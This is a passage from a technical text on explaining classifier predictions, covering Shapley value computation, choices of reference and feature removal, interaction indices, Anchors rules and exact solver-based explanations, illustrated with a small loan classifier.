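In the worst case, about 65,000 repetitions per feature are enough to bring 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the exact values, regardless of the number of features. Real classifiers varied less than in the worst case, and about a thousand repetitions gave fairly small errors. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop of the time, but explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes classifier took over an hour for heart data with 279 features.

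Researchers have proved that no fast algorithm can compute exact Shapley values for every model, unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that for some models the problem is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) gives fast exact algorithms for linear regression, single decision trees and ensembles of regression trees, under some definitions of v(S). It also proves that the problem is intractable for neural networks and some other tree ensembles, even in simplified settings.

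Linear models are the easiest case. If the features are independent, the Shapley value of feature i is its weight times the difference between its value and the average, wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ). An applicant with an average income therefore gets a Shapley value of zero for income, whatever zero point the income scale uses.

### Why trees are fast

A tree's score is the sum of its leaf values, with each leaf counted only if the instance reaches it. By additivity, Shapley values for a tree can therefore be calculated one leaf at a time, treating each leaf as a separate game. Suppose again that an absent feature takes its value from a reference. On the path to a given leaf, p features meet the conditions only with the applicant's value, and q features meet them only with the reference's value. A mixed copy reaches the leaf if it takes all p features from the applicant and all q from the reference.

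When features are added in a random order, one of the p features completes the path only if the other p − 1 came earlier and all q come later. The feature is then credited with the whole leaf value, which happens in a share (p − 1)!q!/(p + q)! of the orders. One of the q features closes the path if all p came earlier and the other q − 1 come later. The leaf value is then subtracted from that feature's credit, which happens in a share p!(q − 1)!/(p + q)! of the orders. With these formulas, there is no need to list subsets of features.

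The loan classifier's scores fit into a tree with six leaves. For the top-row applicant and the all-zero reference, they contribute as follows.

| Leaf | Score | Income | Debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low income, none late | 0.3 | −0.150 | 0 | +0.150 |
| low income, some late | 0.1 | −0.050 | 0 | −0.050 |
| high income, high debt, none late | 0.3 | +0.050 | −0.100 | +0.050 |
| high income, high debt, some late | 0.1 | +0.033 | −0.017 | −0.017 |
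| high income, low debt, none late | 0.9 | +0.300 | +0.300 | +0.300 |
| high income, low debt, some late | 0.7 | +0.117 | +0.117 | −0.233 |
| Sum | | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Tree SHAP, which Lundberg and other colleagues developed after the 2017 paper, uses this structure to explain whole ensembles. According to Sarpong and Commey, its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. Its two common variants differ in what they substitute for an absent feature, so they can return different attributions for the same forest.

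Later algorithms removed one factor of the depth from the running time. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) timed several algorithms on text-classification ensembles with up to 181,000 leaves and depths of up to 100. Tree SHAP took 27 to 1,707 milliseconds per explanation, and its successor Linear TreeSHAP took 7 to 87. Faster algorithms can be more prone to rounding errors, so *QuadraSHAP* also checks whether the attributions still add up to the right total. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes an early version of Linear TreeSHAP that was just as fast in theory but less numerically stable.

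### Better estimates from fewer queries

Neural networks and models behind a website have no leaves to go through, so an estimator must query them on selected subsets of features. *Adalina* (2026) proves that a version of Kernel SHAP needs a number of queries that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. For 100 features and scores between −1 and 1, about two million queries guarantee a total error below 0.1 with 99% certainty. That is far fewer than the roughly 10³⁰ possible subsets, but still too many for a large model. In practice, estimators work with thousands of queries, and recent estimators are much more accurate than earlier ones.

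One improvement, Leverage SHAP, chooses subsets according to how much each can influence the regression. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) shows that its accuracy is guaranteed. Another improvement replaces the linear model with a more flexible one. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) fits boosted trees or another suitable model to the queried scores, computes that model's Shapley values exactly, and uses sampling to correct for the remaining differences. In its experiments, the error was up to 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's.

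A third idea explains a trick that practitioners had used for years without knowing why it worked. They queried each subset together with its complement, the subset of all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, proved that the Shapley value depends only on the differences between such pairs. The reason is visible in the formula, where v(S) and the score of its complement always have the same weight with opposite signs. For the top-row applicant's income, the four pairs give

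1/3 × (0.1 − 0.3) + 1/6 × (0.7 − 0.3) + 1/6 × (0.3 − 0.1) + 1/3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.3

Any part of the model's output that is the same for a subset of features and its complement cancels out of the Shapley values, so modelling it is wasted effort. Fumagalli and colleagues built an estimator, OddSHAP, that fits only the differences. They compared it with other estimators at roughly 100 queries per feature. The table gives the mean squared errors, which are comparable only within a column because the models' outputs have different scales.

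| Estimator | Film reviews, 14 features (1,440 queries) | Health survey, 79 features (5,864 queries) | Crime data, 101 features (11,126 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 0.00062 | 0.0035 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.00062 | 0.75 |
| Regression-adjusted | 0.000031 | 0.00024 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000058 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight tests, but on a tree model for cancer data, a method that assumes no interactions among five or more features had less than a sixth of OddSHAP's error. On the film reviews, where the model was a neural network, the same method's error was about 35 times OddSHAP's. Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed that interactions among many features are weak in their tree models but strong in their neural networks.

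All these estimators choose which subsets to query without using the model's outputs. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a method of the same name that repeatedly estimates how uncertain each attribution is and queries the pair of subsets that should reduce the uncertainty most. In tests with 13 to 111 features, it reached OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the queries. Choosing the subsets for 8,192 queries can take up to about a quarter of an hour on the larger problems, so ShapleyOG is worthwhile when a query takes a tenth of a second or more, while OddSHAP is the better choice when a query takes a hundredth of a second.

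These errors measure how far an estimate is from the exact Shapley value, not how well the exact value explains the decision.

### What one number per feature hides

A second lender might compute its score as 0.1 + 0.3I + 0.3D + 0.2L. For an applicant with all three advantages, this score is also 0.9, and the Shapley values are also 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. If the applicant lost the high income, the second lender's score would fall to 0.6 and it would still approve the loan. The first lender's score would fall to 0.3 and it would refuse. Shapley values therefore don't show whether a feature raises the score on its own or only in combination with another.

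The sickness score is a worse case. The cough has a Shapley value of +1, but if a patient with both symptoms stops coughing, the score rises from 2 to 5. Someone who reads a positive attribution as "without this, the score would be lower" gets the direction wrong.

An interaction index reports the missing information. For a pair of features, Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, give the Shapley interaction index as

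I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] · (v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S))

where S runs over the subsets that contain neither feature. The last bracket compares what the two features add together with what they add separately. A positive index means that they reinforce each other, and a negative one that they are partly redundant or get in each other's way.

For income and debt at the first lender, the bracket is 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6 without a clean payment record and 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 with one, so the index is 0.6. For income and late payments it is 0. At the second lender, every pair has an index of 0. For the sickness score, the index for fever and cough is 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8, which shows a strong interaction that their Shapley values of 1 each do not.

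The number of interactions is a problem, since a hundred features have 4,950 pairs and more than 160,000 triples. Pelegrina and colleagues reduce the work by assuming that interactions above a certain size are absent. If only single features and pairs matter, a model with 20 features needs 210 numbers instead of about a million. They also warn that the general index for larger groups has no clear interpretation. For tree ensembles, *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) computes Shapley values and pair interactions exactly with one algorithm, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* handles groups of any size.

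### Hundreds of words at once

Language models make the problem harder because each word in a long passage can be a feature, and words depend heavily on one another. *SPEX* (2025) reports that earlier general methods for finding interactions could handle only about 20 features. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter, but finding groups of up to five among 100 features still takes about 20,000 queries.

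In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed that the important interactions are usually nested, so if three words matter jointly, pairs of them tend to matter too. Boosted trees are good at learning such patterns. The method hides random sets of words, records the language model's output for each set, fits boosted trees to the results, and extracts the strongest interactions from the trees. It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. For a film review of 256 words, their tests used between about 4,100 and 16,400 queries. In question-answering tests, they treated whole sentences as the features, which is also practical for texts of many thousands of words.

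Butler and colleagues used R² to measure how well each explanation predicted the model's output when random words were removed. ProxySPEX scored about 15% to 25% higher than a linear model with one weight per word. They cite an earlier finding that SHAP's R² was below zero on such data, meaning its attributions predicted the output worse than a constant would.

That comparison is a little unfair to Shapley values, as the loan classifier shows. Over its eight kinds of applicant, LIME's equal-weight fit has an R² of 0.71. The Shapley explanation has the same three coefficients but an R² of 0.42, because its intercept is 0.1 instead of −0.05, which makes it exact for the applicant and the reference. Completeness therefore makes the explanation less accurate for inputs between those two, and random deletions mostly produce such inputs.

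Including interactions also has a drawback, because the explanation can become long. In two of the tests, ProxySPEX needed about 200 terms to describe a single output as well as its full set of trees did. A developer can search such a list by computer, but it would not be a usable reason to give a refused applicant.

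## What does it mean to remove a feature?

The Shapley formula needs a score v(S) for every subset of the features, but a trained classifier can compute a score only when every feature has a value. If someone deletes the income from a loan application, for example, the lender's formula cannot compute a score. Removing a feature therefore means replacing its value, and the replacement is called the reference. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) counts 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, including LIME and SHAP.

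Four kinds of removal matter most here. In the formulas, x_S is the instance's values for the features in S, R is the set of removed features, and E is an average.

- Fixed reference: v(S) = f(x_S, r_R). The removed features take their values from one chosen reference r, such as the all-zero applicant or a grey image.
- Population draws: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The removed features take their values from a random member of the population, and the score is the average over many such draws.
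- Conditional draws: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The average covers only those members of the population who share the instance's values for the features in S.
- Retraining: v(S) = f_S(x_S). Here f_S is a new model trained on the features in S alone.

The first three query the original model. Retraining produces a different model for each subset of features (1,024 models for ten features), so it shows what an algorithm can learn from the data with and without a feature.

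*Explaining by Removing* argues that neither blurring nor LIME's method for categories in tabular data fully removes a feature. Blurring part of a photograph hides fine detail but leaves a mountain recognisable. LIME replaces a category with a different one, so the replacement still depends on the original value.

### One applicant, several references

The top-row applicant's Shapley values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 depend on using the all-zero applicant as the reference. Suppose we use population draws instead, and each feature is independently 1 for half the population. The average score is then 0.35 when we know nothing about the applicant. Learning that income is high raises the score by 0.15 if debt is unknown and by 0.3 if we know that debt is low. Income therefore gets the average of the two, 0.225, and so does debt. The clean payment record gets 0.1 instead of 0.2, because half the population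 has one. The three values add up to 0.55, the difference between the applicant's score of 0.9 and the average of 0.35.

The choice matters even more for the fourth-row applicant, whom the lender refused despite a high income.

| Applicant | Reference | Score at the reference | Income | Debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top row (0.9) | all-zero applicant | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
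| top row (0.9) | population | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.1 |
| fourth row (0.1) | all-zero applicant | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fourth row (0.1) | population | 0.35 | 0.075 | −0.225 | −0.1 |
| fourth row (0.1) | top-row applicant | 0.9 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

The all-zero applicant has the same low score as the fourth-row applicant, so there is no difference to explain and every feature gets zero. Population draws give the irrelevant high income a small positive value, as LIME did, because some averages include people with low debt. Comparing the applicant with someone the lender approved is most useful, and the resulting explanation is mostly about debt.

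Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, see the freedom to choose a fixed reference as an advantage. If a refused applicant wants to know what to work on, the reference can have the same age as the applicant, so that none of the decision is attributed to age. They concede that somebody has to choose the reference and keep it in mind when reading the result. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) argues for starting from the model's average output instead, because any single reference can be arbitrary.

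The average score over applicants can differ from the score of an average applicant. For the loan formula both are 0.35, but only because the formula is a sum of products of independent features. If we instead explain the label, with approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the population average is 0.25, while an applicant with 0.5 for every feature scores 0.35 and is refused, so the label is 0.

There are also two ways to draw values from the population. Kernel SHAP takes all the removed values from one person, while an older method, Quantitative Input Influence, draws each value separately. If everyone with a high income had low debt and everyone else had high debt, the average score would be 0.5 with the first method and 0.35 with the second.

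### Two identical features

Sarpong and Commey point out that population draws and conditional draws agree only if the features are independent. The difference is easiest to see in an example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Features A and B are both 1 for half the population and both 0 for the other half, so they are always equal. The model simply returns A and never reads B. For an instance with A = B = 1, the scores are:

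| Known features | Population draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of A** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Shapley value of B** | 0 | 0.25 |

The scores differ only when B alone is known. Population draws fill in A at random, so knowing B doesn't help. Conditional draws use only people with B = 1, who all have A = 1. Population draws therefore give A all the credit, while conditional draws split it equally between A and B. Retraining would also split it, because a model trained on B alone would predict just as well as one trained on A.

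### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional draws, but their software used population draws as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that SHAP should have been defined with population draws in the first place. They distinguished a person's actual characteristics from the numbers entered into a program. Income and debt may be correlated in the world, but someone running the program can change the income and leave the debt as it is. Population draws describe the effect of such a change to the input, and calculating it requires no knowledge of how the features influence one another in the world. Changing B never changes the output of the example model, so by their argument B should receive no attribution.

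Sundararajan and Najmi also object to giving credit to features that a model doesn't use. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. When they used conditional draws from the training data, the other seven got credit as well. An auditor might require a lender to ignore a certain feature, and conditional draws could make it look as if the lender had broken the rule.

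Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, take the opposite view of the same property. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its overall Shapley value for sex was zero when calculated with population draws. Conditional draws gave similar explanations for both networks. Frye and colleagues conclude that population draws can conceal a bias that works through other features.

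Changing the entry for sex did have almost no effect on the second network, but its predictions still carried nearly the same information about sex. An auditor needs the first fact to check whether a lender's program uses a forbidden entry, and the second to look for proxies.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, concluded that the choice depends on the application. Their first experiment used a linear model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from population draws. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the Shapley value from population draws is exactly how much the score would fall if the feature moved to the average. Janzing and colleagues' experiments have the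 same weakness, because the researchers took this quantity as the correct answer and then measured how far each method was from it.

Chen and colleagues' second experiment is a fairer test. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. With conditional draws, more of the 40 genes ranked near the top, because dropped genes got credit for being correlated with the ones the model had kept. Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit by using population draws with an elastic net, a form of regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting that model took seconds, while the calculations for the conditional draws took six hours.

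Frye and colleagues offer further evidence that conditional draws describe the data. They trained one random forest to predict from ten yes/no features whether a person had used LSD, then a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of those features. The first forest's conditional Shapley values agreed with the average gains in accuracy from adding each feature and retraining. Theory predicts this agreement for a good model, because if f gives the true probability of the outcome, its conditional average is the true probability given the known features.

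In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) find serious faults in both choices. With conditional draws, an explanation depends on which features someone chooses to list. Suppose the lender's files also record whether each applicant has a steady job, and that the applicants with steady jobs are exactly those with high incomes. The classifier doesn't use this new feature. For the top-row applicant, adding it changes the conditional Shapley values as follows.

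| Features listed | Income | Steady job | Debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without the job | 0.225 | – | 0.225 | 0.1 |
| with the job | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Income and job together get 0.2, less than income got alone, and debt gets more than before. This happens because, in a random order, debt now has a two-thirds chance of coming after at least one of the two features that reveal income. Two auditors could therefore report different numbers for the same model and applicant. Kumar and colleagues recommend Shapley values only in narrow settings where their meaning is clear.

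The dispute was still open in 2026. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, regards the two versions as answers to different questions and notes that recent releases of Tree SHAP use population draws by default. Standard software therefore usually computes the version of Shapley values that Janzing and colleagues defended.

### Inputs that cannot exist

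Population draws can create unrealistic inputs, which is a problem even for someone who only wants to know about the model. Suppose an application lists an income of 50,000, a debt of 10,000 and the ratio of debt to income, 0.2. If a population draw replaces only the ratio, the new input might combine the same income and debt with a ratio of 3. No real application looks like this, so the model was never trained to score it sensibly. A fixed reference can cause the same problem. Kumar and colleagues use a similar example, in which one feature is the product of two others, to show that an explanation of a realistic instance can depend on how the model behaves where it has no data.

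Frye and colleagues measured the harm with artificial data. Each data point had 20 features. In 99% of the points, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. The researchers trained isolation forests, a kind of tree ensemble for finding unusual points, which identified every outlier. An explanation counted as correct if the first five features had the five largest Shapley values. With population draws, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. With conditional draws, the error rate was much lower at every noise level.

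The researchers judged correctness by how they had generated the data, not by what happened inside the forests. But they also showed where the errors came from. A population draw often combines readings of 0 with readings of 1, and that combination is what makes a point an outlier. The forests gave these mixtures high outlier scores, so the procedure was creating the pattern it was supposed to explain.

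Unrealistic inputs also make it possible to hide discrimination from an auditor. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP uses. A dishonest lender could use a forbidden feature for applications that look realistic and a harmless rule for the rest, and an auditor using Kernel SHAP would mostly see the harmless rule.

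None of this affects the eight-row loan classifier, because its formula gives every combination of feature values a sensible score. The danger is greatest for a flexible model with closely related features.

### Finding realistic replacements

Conditional draws avoid impossible inputs, but they require estimating the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, for every subset of features. The simplest way is to average over the training examples that match the instance exactly on the known features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails for continuous features. If nobody else has exactly the same income, debt or age as the applicant, fixing any one of these features leaves only the applicant. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, so averaging over the possible orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise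 to the diabetes data was enough to produce this result. Accepting near matches helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear rule for how near they should be, and different choices gave different attributions.

Frye and colleagues proposed two alternatives. One trains a generative model to fill in realistic values for the missing features. The other trains a model to predict the classifier's average output directly from the known features, which works because the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error.

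Training a separate predictor for every subset of features is slow. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, sped this up with TabPFN, a neural network trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It can make predictions for a new table from the examples in it, without further training. On abalone data, TabPFN was 3.3% more accurate than the best earlier method and took four minutes instead of about twelve hours, although it ran on a graphics processor and the earlier method did not. On census data with 14 features and 16,384 subsets, it took three days instead of 35 but was slightly less accurate than tree-based methods.

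In their results, the gap between the two kinds of removal was also proportionally larger when the features were more correlated. In the abalone data, where the average correlation was 0.89, population draws had an error of 8.7, against 1.1 for TabPFN. In the census data, where the numerical features had an average correlation of 0.06, the errors were 0.041 for population draws and 0.029 for TabPFN. The conditional average minimises this error by definition, so the figures measure how much the two kinds of removal differ and can't establish which is better.

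Gnasso adds a way to calculate the uncertainty of conditional Shapley values that measure a feature's importance across a whole population. In a test with five features and 500 observations, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. But the features were independent, so the test didn't involve the correlations that make conditional draws difficult.

Another remedy is to train the model to handle missing features. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by restoring words hidden behind a blank marker. To remove a word from its input, one can replace it with the same marker, which the model has encountered throughout training. This solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it isn't available for a black box that somebody else has already trained.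 It also brings back the sharing of credit, because the model learns to infer hidden words from visible ones, so hiding one of two words that carry the same information may change very little.

### Causes among the features

Conditional draws treat correlation as symmetrical, but causes are not. Having a high income may help people to pay off debt, while paying off debt doesn't raise their income. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) therefore replaces the conditional average with

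v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where "do" means that someone sets the features in S to these values in the world. Anything they cause then changes too, but their own causes do not. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for changes to the program's input, which have no effect on the other inputs. The word "interventional" is ambiguous for the same reason: many papers use it for population draws, while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for the causal version.

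A different approach changes the orders in which features can be added. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, use only orders in which causes come before their effects. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies them to genetic data. For the model that reads A and ignores its identical twin B, the methods give these results:

| Method | Credit for A (read) | Credit for B (not read) |
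|---|---|---|
| Population draws | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional draws | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Causal, if A and B have a common cause | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if A causes B | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if B causes A | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Asymmetric with conditional draws, if B causes A | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the only feature the model uses gets no credit. This makes sense if the question is where the outcome originated, but it would be a very misleading description of the model.

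*RelShap* (2026) requires less knowledge, only that one feature determines another, as a postcode determines a region. It fills in a removed region from the postcode if that is known, but draws a removed postcode from the population even when the region is known. In a linear model with these two features, the postcode therefore gains half of the credit that the region would receive if removed features were always drawn from the population.

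The causal methods depend on information that is not in the model and usually not in the data, so people who disagree about whether B causes A will get different explanations of the same decision. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation of the asymmetric version.

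## Can a black box be given an if-then rule like a tree's?

An attribution doesn't show which other instances it applies to. Someone who learns that "not" counted in favour of the review "This movie is not bad" might expect the word to help other reviews too, but in "not good" it has the opposite effect. A path through a decision tree avoids this misunderstanding because it is a rule whose conditions define the instances it covers. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) set out to find such rules for any classifier, using only queries to it.

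Their method, also called Anchors, looks for conditions that are true of the instance and under which the classifier almost always gives the same label. For the review, the conditions are that the text contains both "not" and "bad". Two numbers describe a rule A for an instance x:

- Precision is the probability that f(z) = f(x), where z is a random input that meets the conditions of A.
- Coverage is the probability that a random input meets those conditions.

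An anchor is a rule with a precision of at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. If several rules qualify, the method selects the one with the largest coverage. A sufficient reason is stricter because it allows no exceptions.

For the top-row loan applicant, these are all the possible rules, assuming that the eight kinds of applicant are equally common.

| Conditions for "approve" | Precision | Coverage |
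|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 1 |
| no late payments | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| high income | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| low debt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| high income, no late payments | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| low debt, no late payments | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| high income, low debt | 1 | 0.25 |
| all three | 1 | 0.125 |

Only the last two rules reach 0.95, and the shorter one has the larger coverage. The anchor is therefore "if income is high and debt is low, approve", the same rule the decision tree gave. For the fourth-row applicant, "if debt is high, refuse" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. This rule leaves out the high-income condition that the tree's path included.

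### Building the rule

With many features there are too many rules to test, and sampling can only estimate their precision. Anchors therefore builds rules one condition at a time:

1. Start with a rule that has no conditions.
2. Make candidates by adding one more condition that is true of the instance.
3. Draw random inputs that meet each candidate's conditions, query the classifier, and estimate the precision. Most of the queries go to candidates that are hard to tell apart.
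4. Keep the ten candidates with the highest estimates.
5. If the lower confidence limit of a candidate's precision is above τ, the candidate is an anchor. Remember the anchor with the largest coverage so far.
6. Return to step 2 with the candidates from step 4. Discard any new candidate whose coverage is no larger than that of the best anchor, because further conditions can only reduce it. Stop when no candidates are left.

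In 2018, finding a rule took from a few seconds to a few minutes per explanation. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard software for text looks for the shortest rule rather than the one with the highest coverage, because coverage can take a lot of computation to measure and shorter rules tend to have higher coverage.

The search always ends, because a rule that lists every feature of the instance has a precision of 1, but rules nearly that long are of little use. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicted that a man earned more than $50,000, with a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change to his data would have reversed the prediction, and his anchor had nine conditions on 12 features.

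### Predicting the model from one rule

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could use anchors to predict a classifier's behaviour. The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They saw some of a model's predictions, then one explanation from LIME or Anchors, and predicted the model's output for new instances. They could answer "I don't know". Two tasks used tabular data, one on income and one on rearrest, and two used a system that answers questions about a picture.

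| Task | Correct with no explanation | Correct with LIME | Correct with an anchor | Answered with LIME | Answered with an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Rearrest | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| First picture | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Second picture | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

The percentages of correct answers count only the questions that participants chose to answer. With anchors they answered about half as many as with LIME, so they made fewer correct predictions in total but far fewer wrong ones. They also took less time, for example 13 seconds per income prediction instead of 28.5. After a second explanation, however, they got a smaller share of their income answers right with anchors (87.4%) than with LIME (89.9%).

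A single rule may apply to very few instances. For a neural network that predicted rearrest, the average anchor covered 1.1% of the test data. For a boosted-tree model of the same problem, ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half of the data.

### Which inputs count

Precision and coverage both depend on how the software draws random inputs. Suppose one in five loan applicants has a high income and, independently, one in five has low debt. The lender then refuses 96% of applicants. The rule "refuse", with no conditions, has a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 1, so by the definition it is the best anchor for every refusal. "If there are late payments, refuse" also passes the threshold, although the payment record never affects the label. These rules predict the lender's decisions well without giving a reason for them.

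For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues fixed the values in the rule and took the other values from real rows. For text, they replaced the other words with similar words of the same grammatical type. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes a version that replaces them with a marker for an unknown word. This version treats each occurrence of a word separately, whereas LIME removes all occurrences together.

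For images, Anchors keeps some patches and lays them over a different picture. A network still recognised a beagle with more than 90% confidence when parts of its head appeared in scenes with water, sky or a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that such images are quite unrealistic. The rule may be correct for these collages and still fail on other photographs of dogs.

### Rules without exceptions

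Queries can reveal an exception to a rule, but they can prove there are none only if they cover every input that meets the rule's conditions. That would take about a billion queries for a rule with three conditions on 33 yes/no features, and it is impossible with continuous features.

Exact methods avoid this by expressing the model itself as constraints that a solver can process. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that this works for many kinds of model if a mathematical description is available. A lender could compute exact reasons for its own decisions because it has that description, which an applicant with access only to the lender's website lacks.

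The procedure is the same as for removing redundant features from a tree's path, except that a solver replaces the walk through the tree. For each feature it frees, the solver either finds an input that has the same values for the features still fixed but gets a different label, or proves that none exists.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, illustrate this with a small boosted-tree model that sorts animals into seven classes. Each class has its own tree, which assigns a score using a single test, and the class with the highest score wins. A bear gives milk, so "mammal" scores 0.3615. No other class can score more than the 0.2853 that "bird" gets for feathers, so the solver can let every feature except milk vary without changing the prediction. Milk has to stay fixed because an animal with feathers and no milk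 would be classified as a bird, so the exact reason for the prediction is "gives milk".

For a random forest, the constraints describe every path in every tree and the majority vote. For boosted trees, they describe the sum of the scores. In both cases, the solver runs one search per feature.

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that an exact reason guarantees the label but not the model's confidence. A high income and low debt guarantee approval, for example, but the score may be 0.7 or 0.9. Exact reasons can also be too narrow, because they fix each feature at a single value, such as an income of exactly 51,800. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) widens these values into ranges that still guarantee the label, and tests the method on random forests.

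### How large a network can solvers handle?

Such rules are much harder to find for neural networks. Checking a single set of features is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and an image may need hundreds of checks. Researchers therefore usually accept a weaker guarantee, which holds only if the pixels outside the set stay close to their original values.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output, so any set of pixels sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a check fails, the method tests the counterexample on the original network. If the original network keeps its label, the method splits some merged neurons and tries again. The method cut the average time per image from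 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for traffic signs.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) lets many pixels vary at once. This is risky because two features can each be unnecessary while at least one of them is needed. For example, if a lender would refuse an applicant for either low income or high debt, and the applicant has both, letting one feature vary won't change the decision, but letting both vary could. FAME therefore adds up the largest effects that the varying pixels could have on the network's output, using bounds that may overestimate the total but never underestimate it. The pixels that stay fixed are always sufficient for the decision, but some may be unnecessary.

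Boumazouza and colleagues applied this method to a network with five convolutional layers that classifies images of 32 × 32 pixels. Exact solvers ran out of time or memory on this network. FAME took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor, and more than half of the pixels remained fixed. The guarantee covered changes of at most 2/255 of the brightness range, which a person would hardly notice. It did not cover larger changes, such as a free pixel turning from white to black.

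Those results are still far from applying to the networks in everyday use, and Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification methods are still limited for state-of-the-art models. Exact reasons are already practical for the boosted trees that banks might use on a table of applicants. Ignatiev and colleagues computed them in less than ten seconds per case on average, even on their hardest dataset.

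### Exact checks of Anchors and LIME

Solvers can also look for exceptions to explanations from other methods. Anchors gave the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins" to explain why the animal model classified a pit viper as a reptile. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The model also doesn't test for hair or teeth. The solver repaired the rule to "no feathers, milk, fins or legs, but a backbone and a tail".

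Ignatiev and colleagues repeated this check for every distinct case in five datasets, using models with 50 trees per class. The table shows how many explanations had at least one exception among all possible inputs.

| Dataset | LIME: with an exception | Anchors: with an exception | Average conditions, Anchors | Average conditions, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
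| Online loans | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
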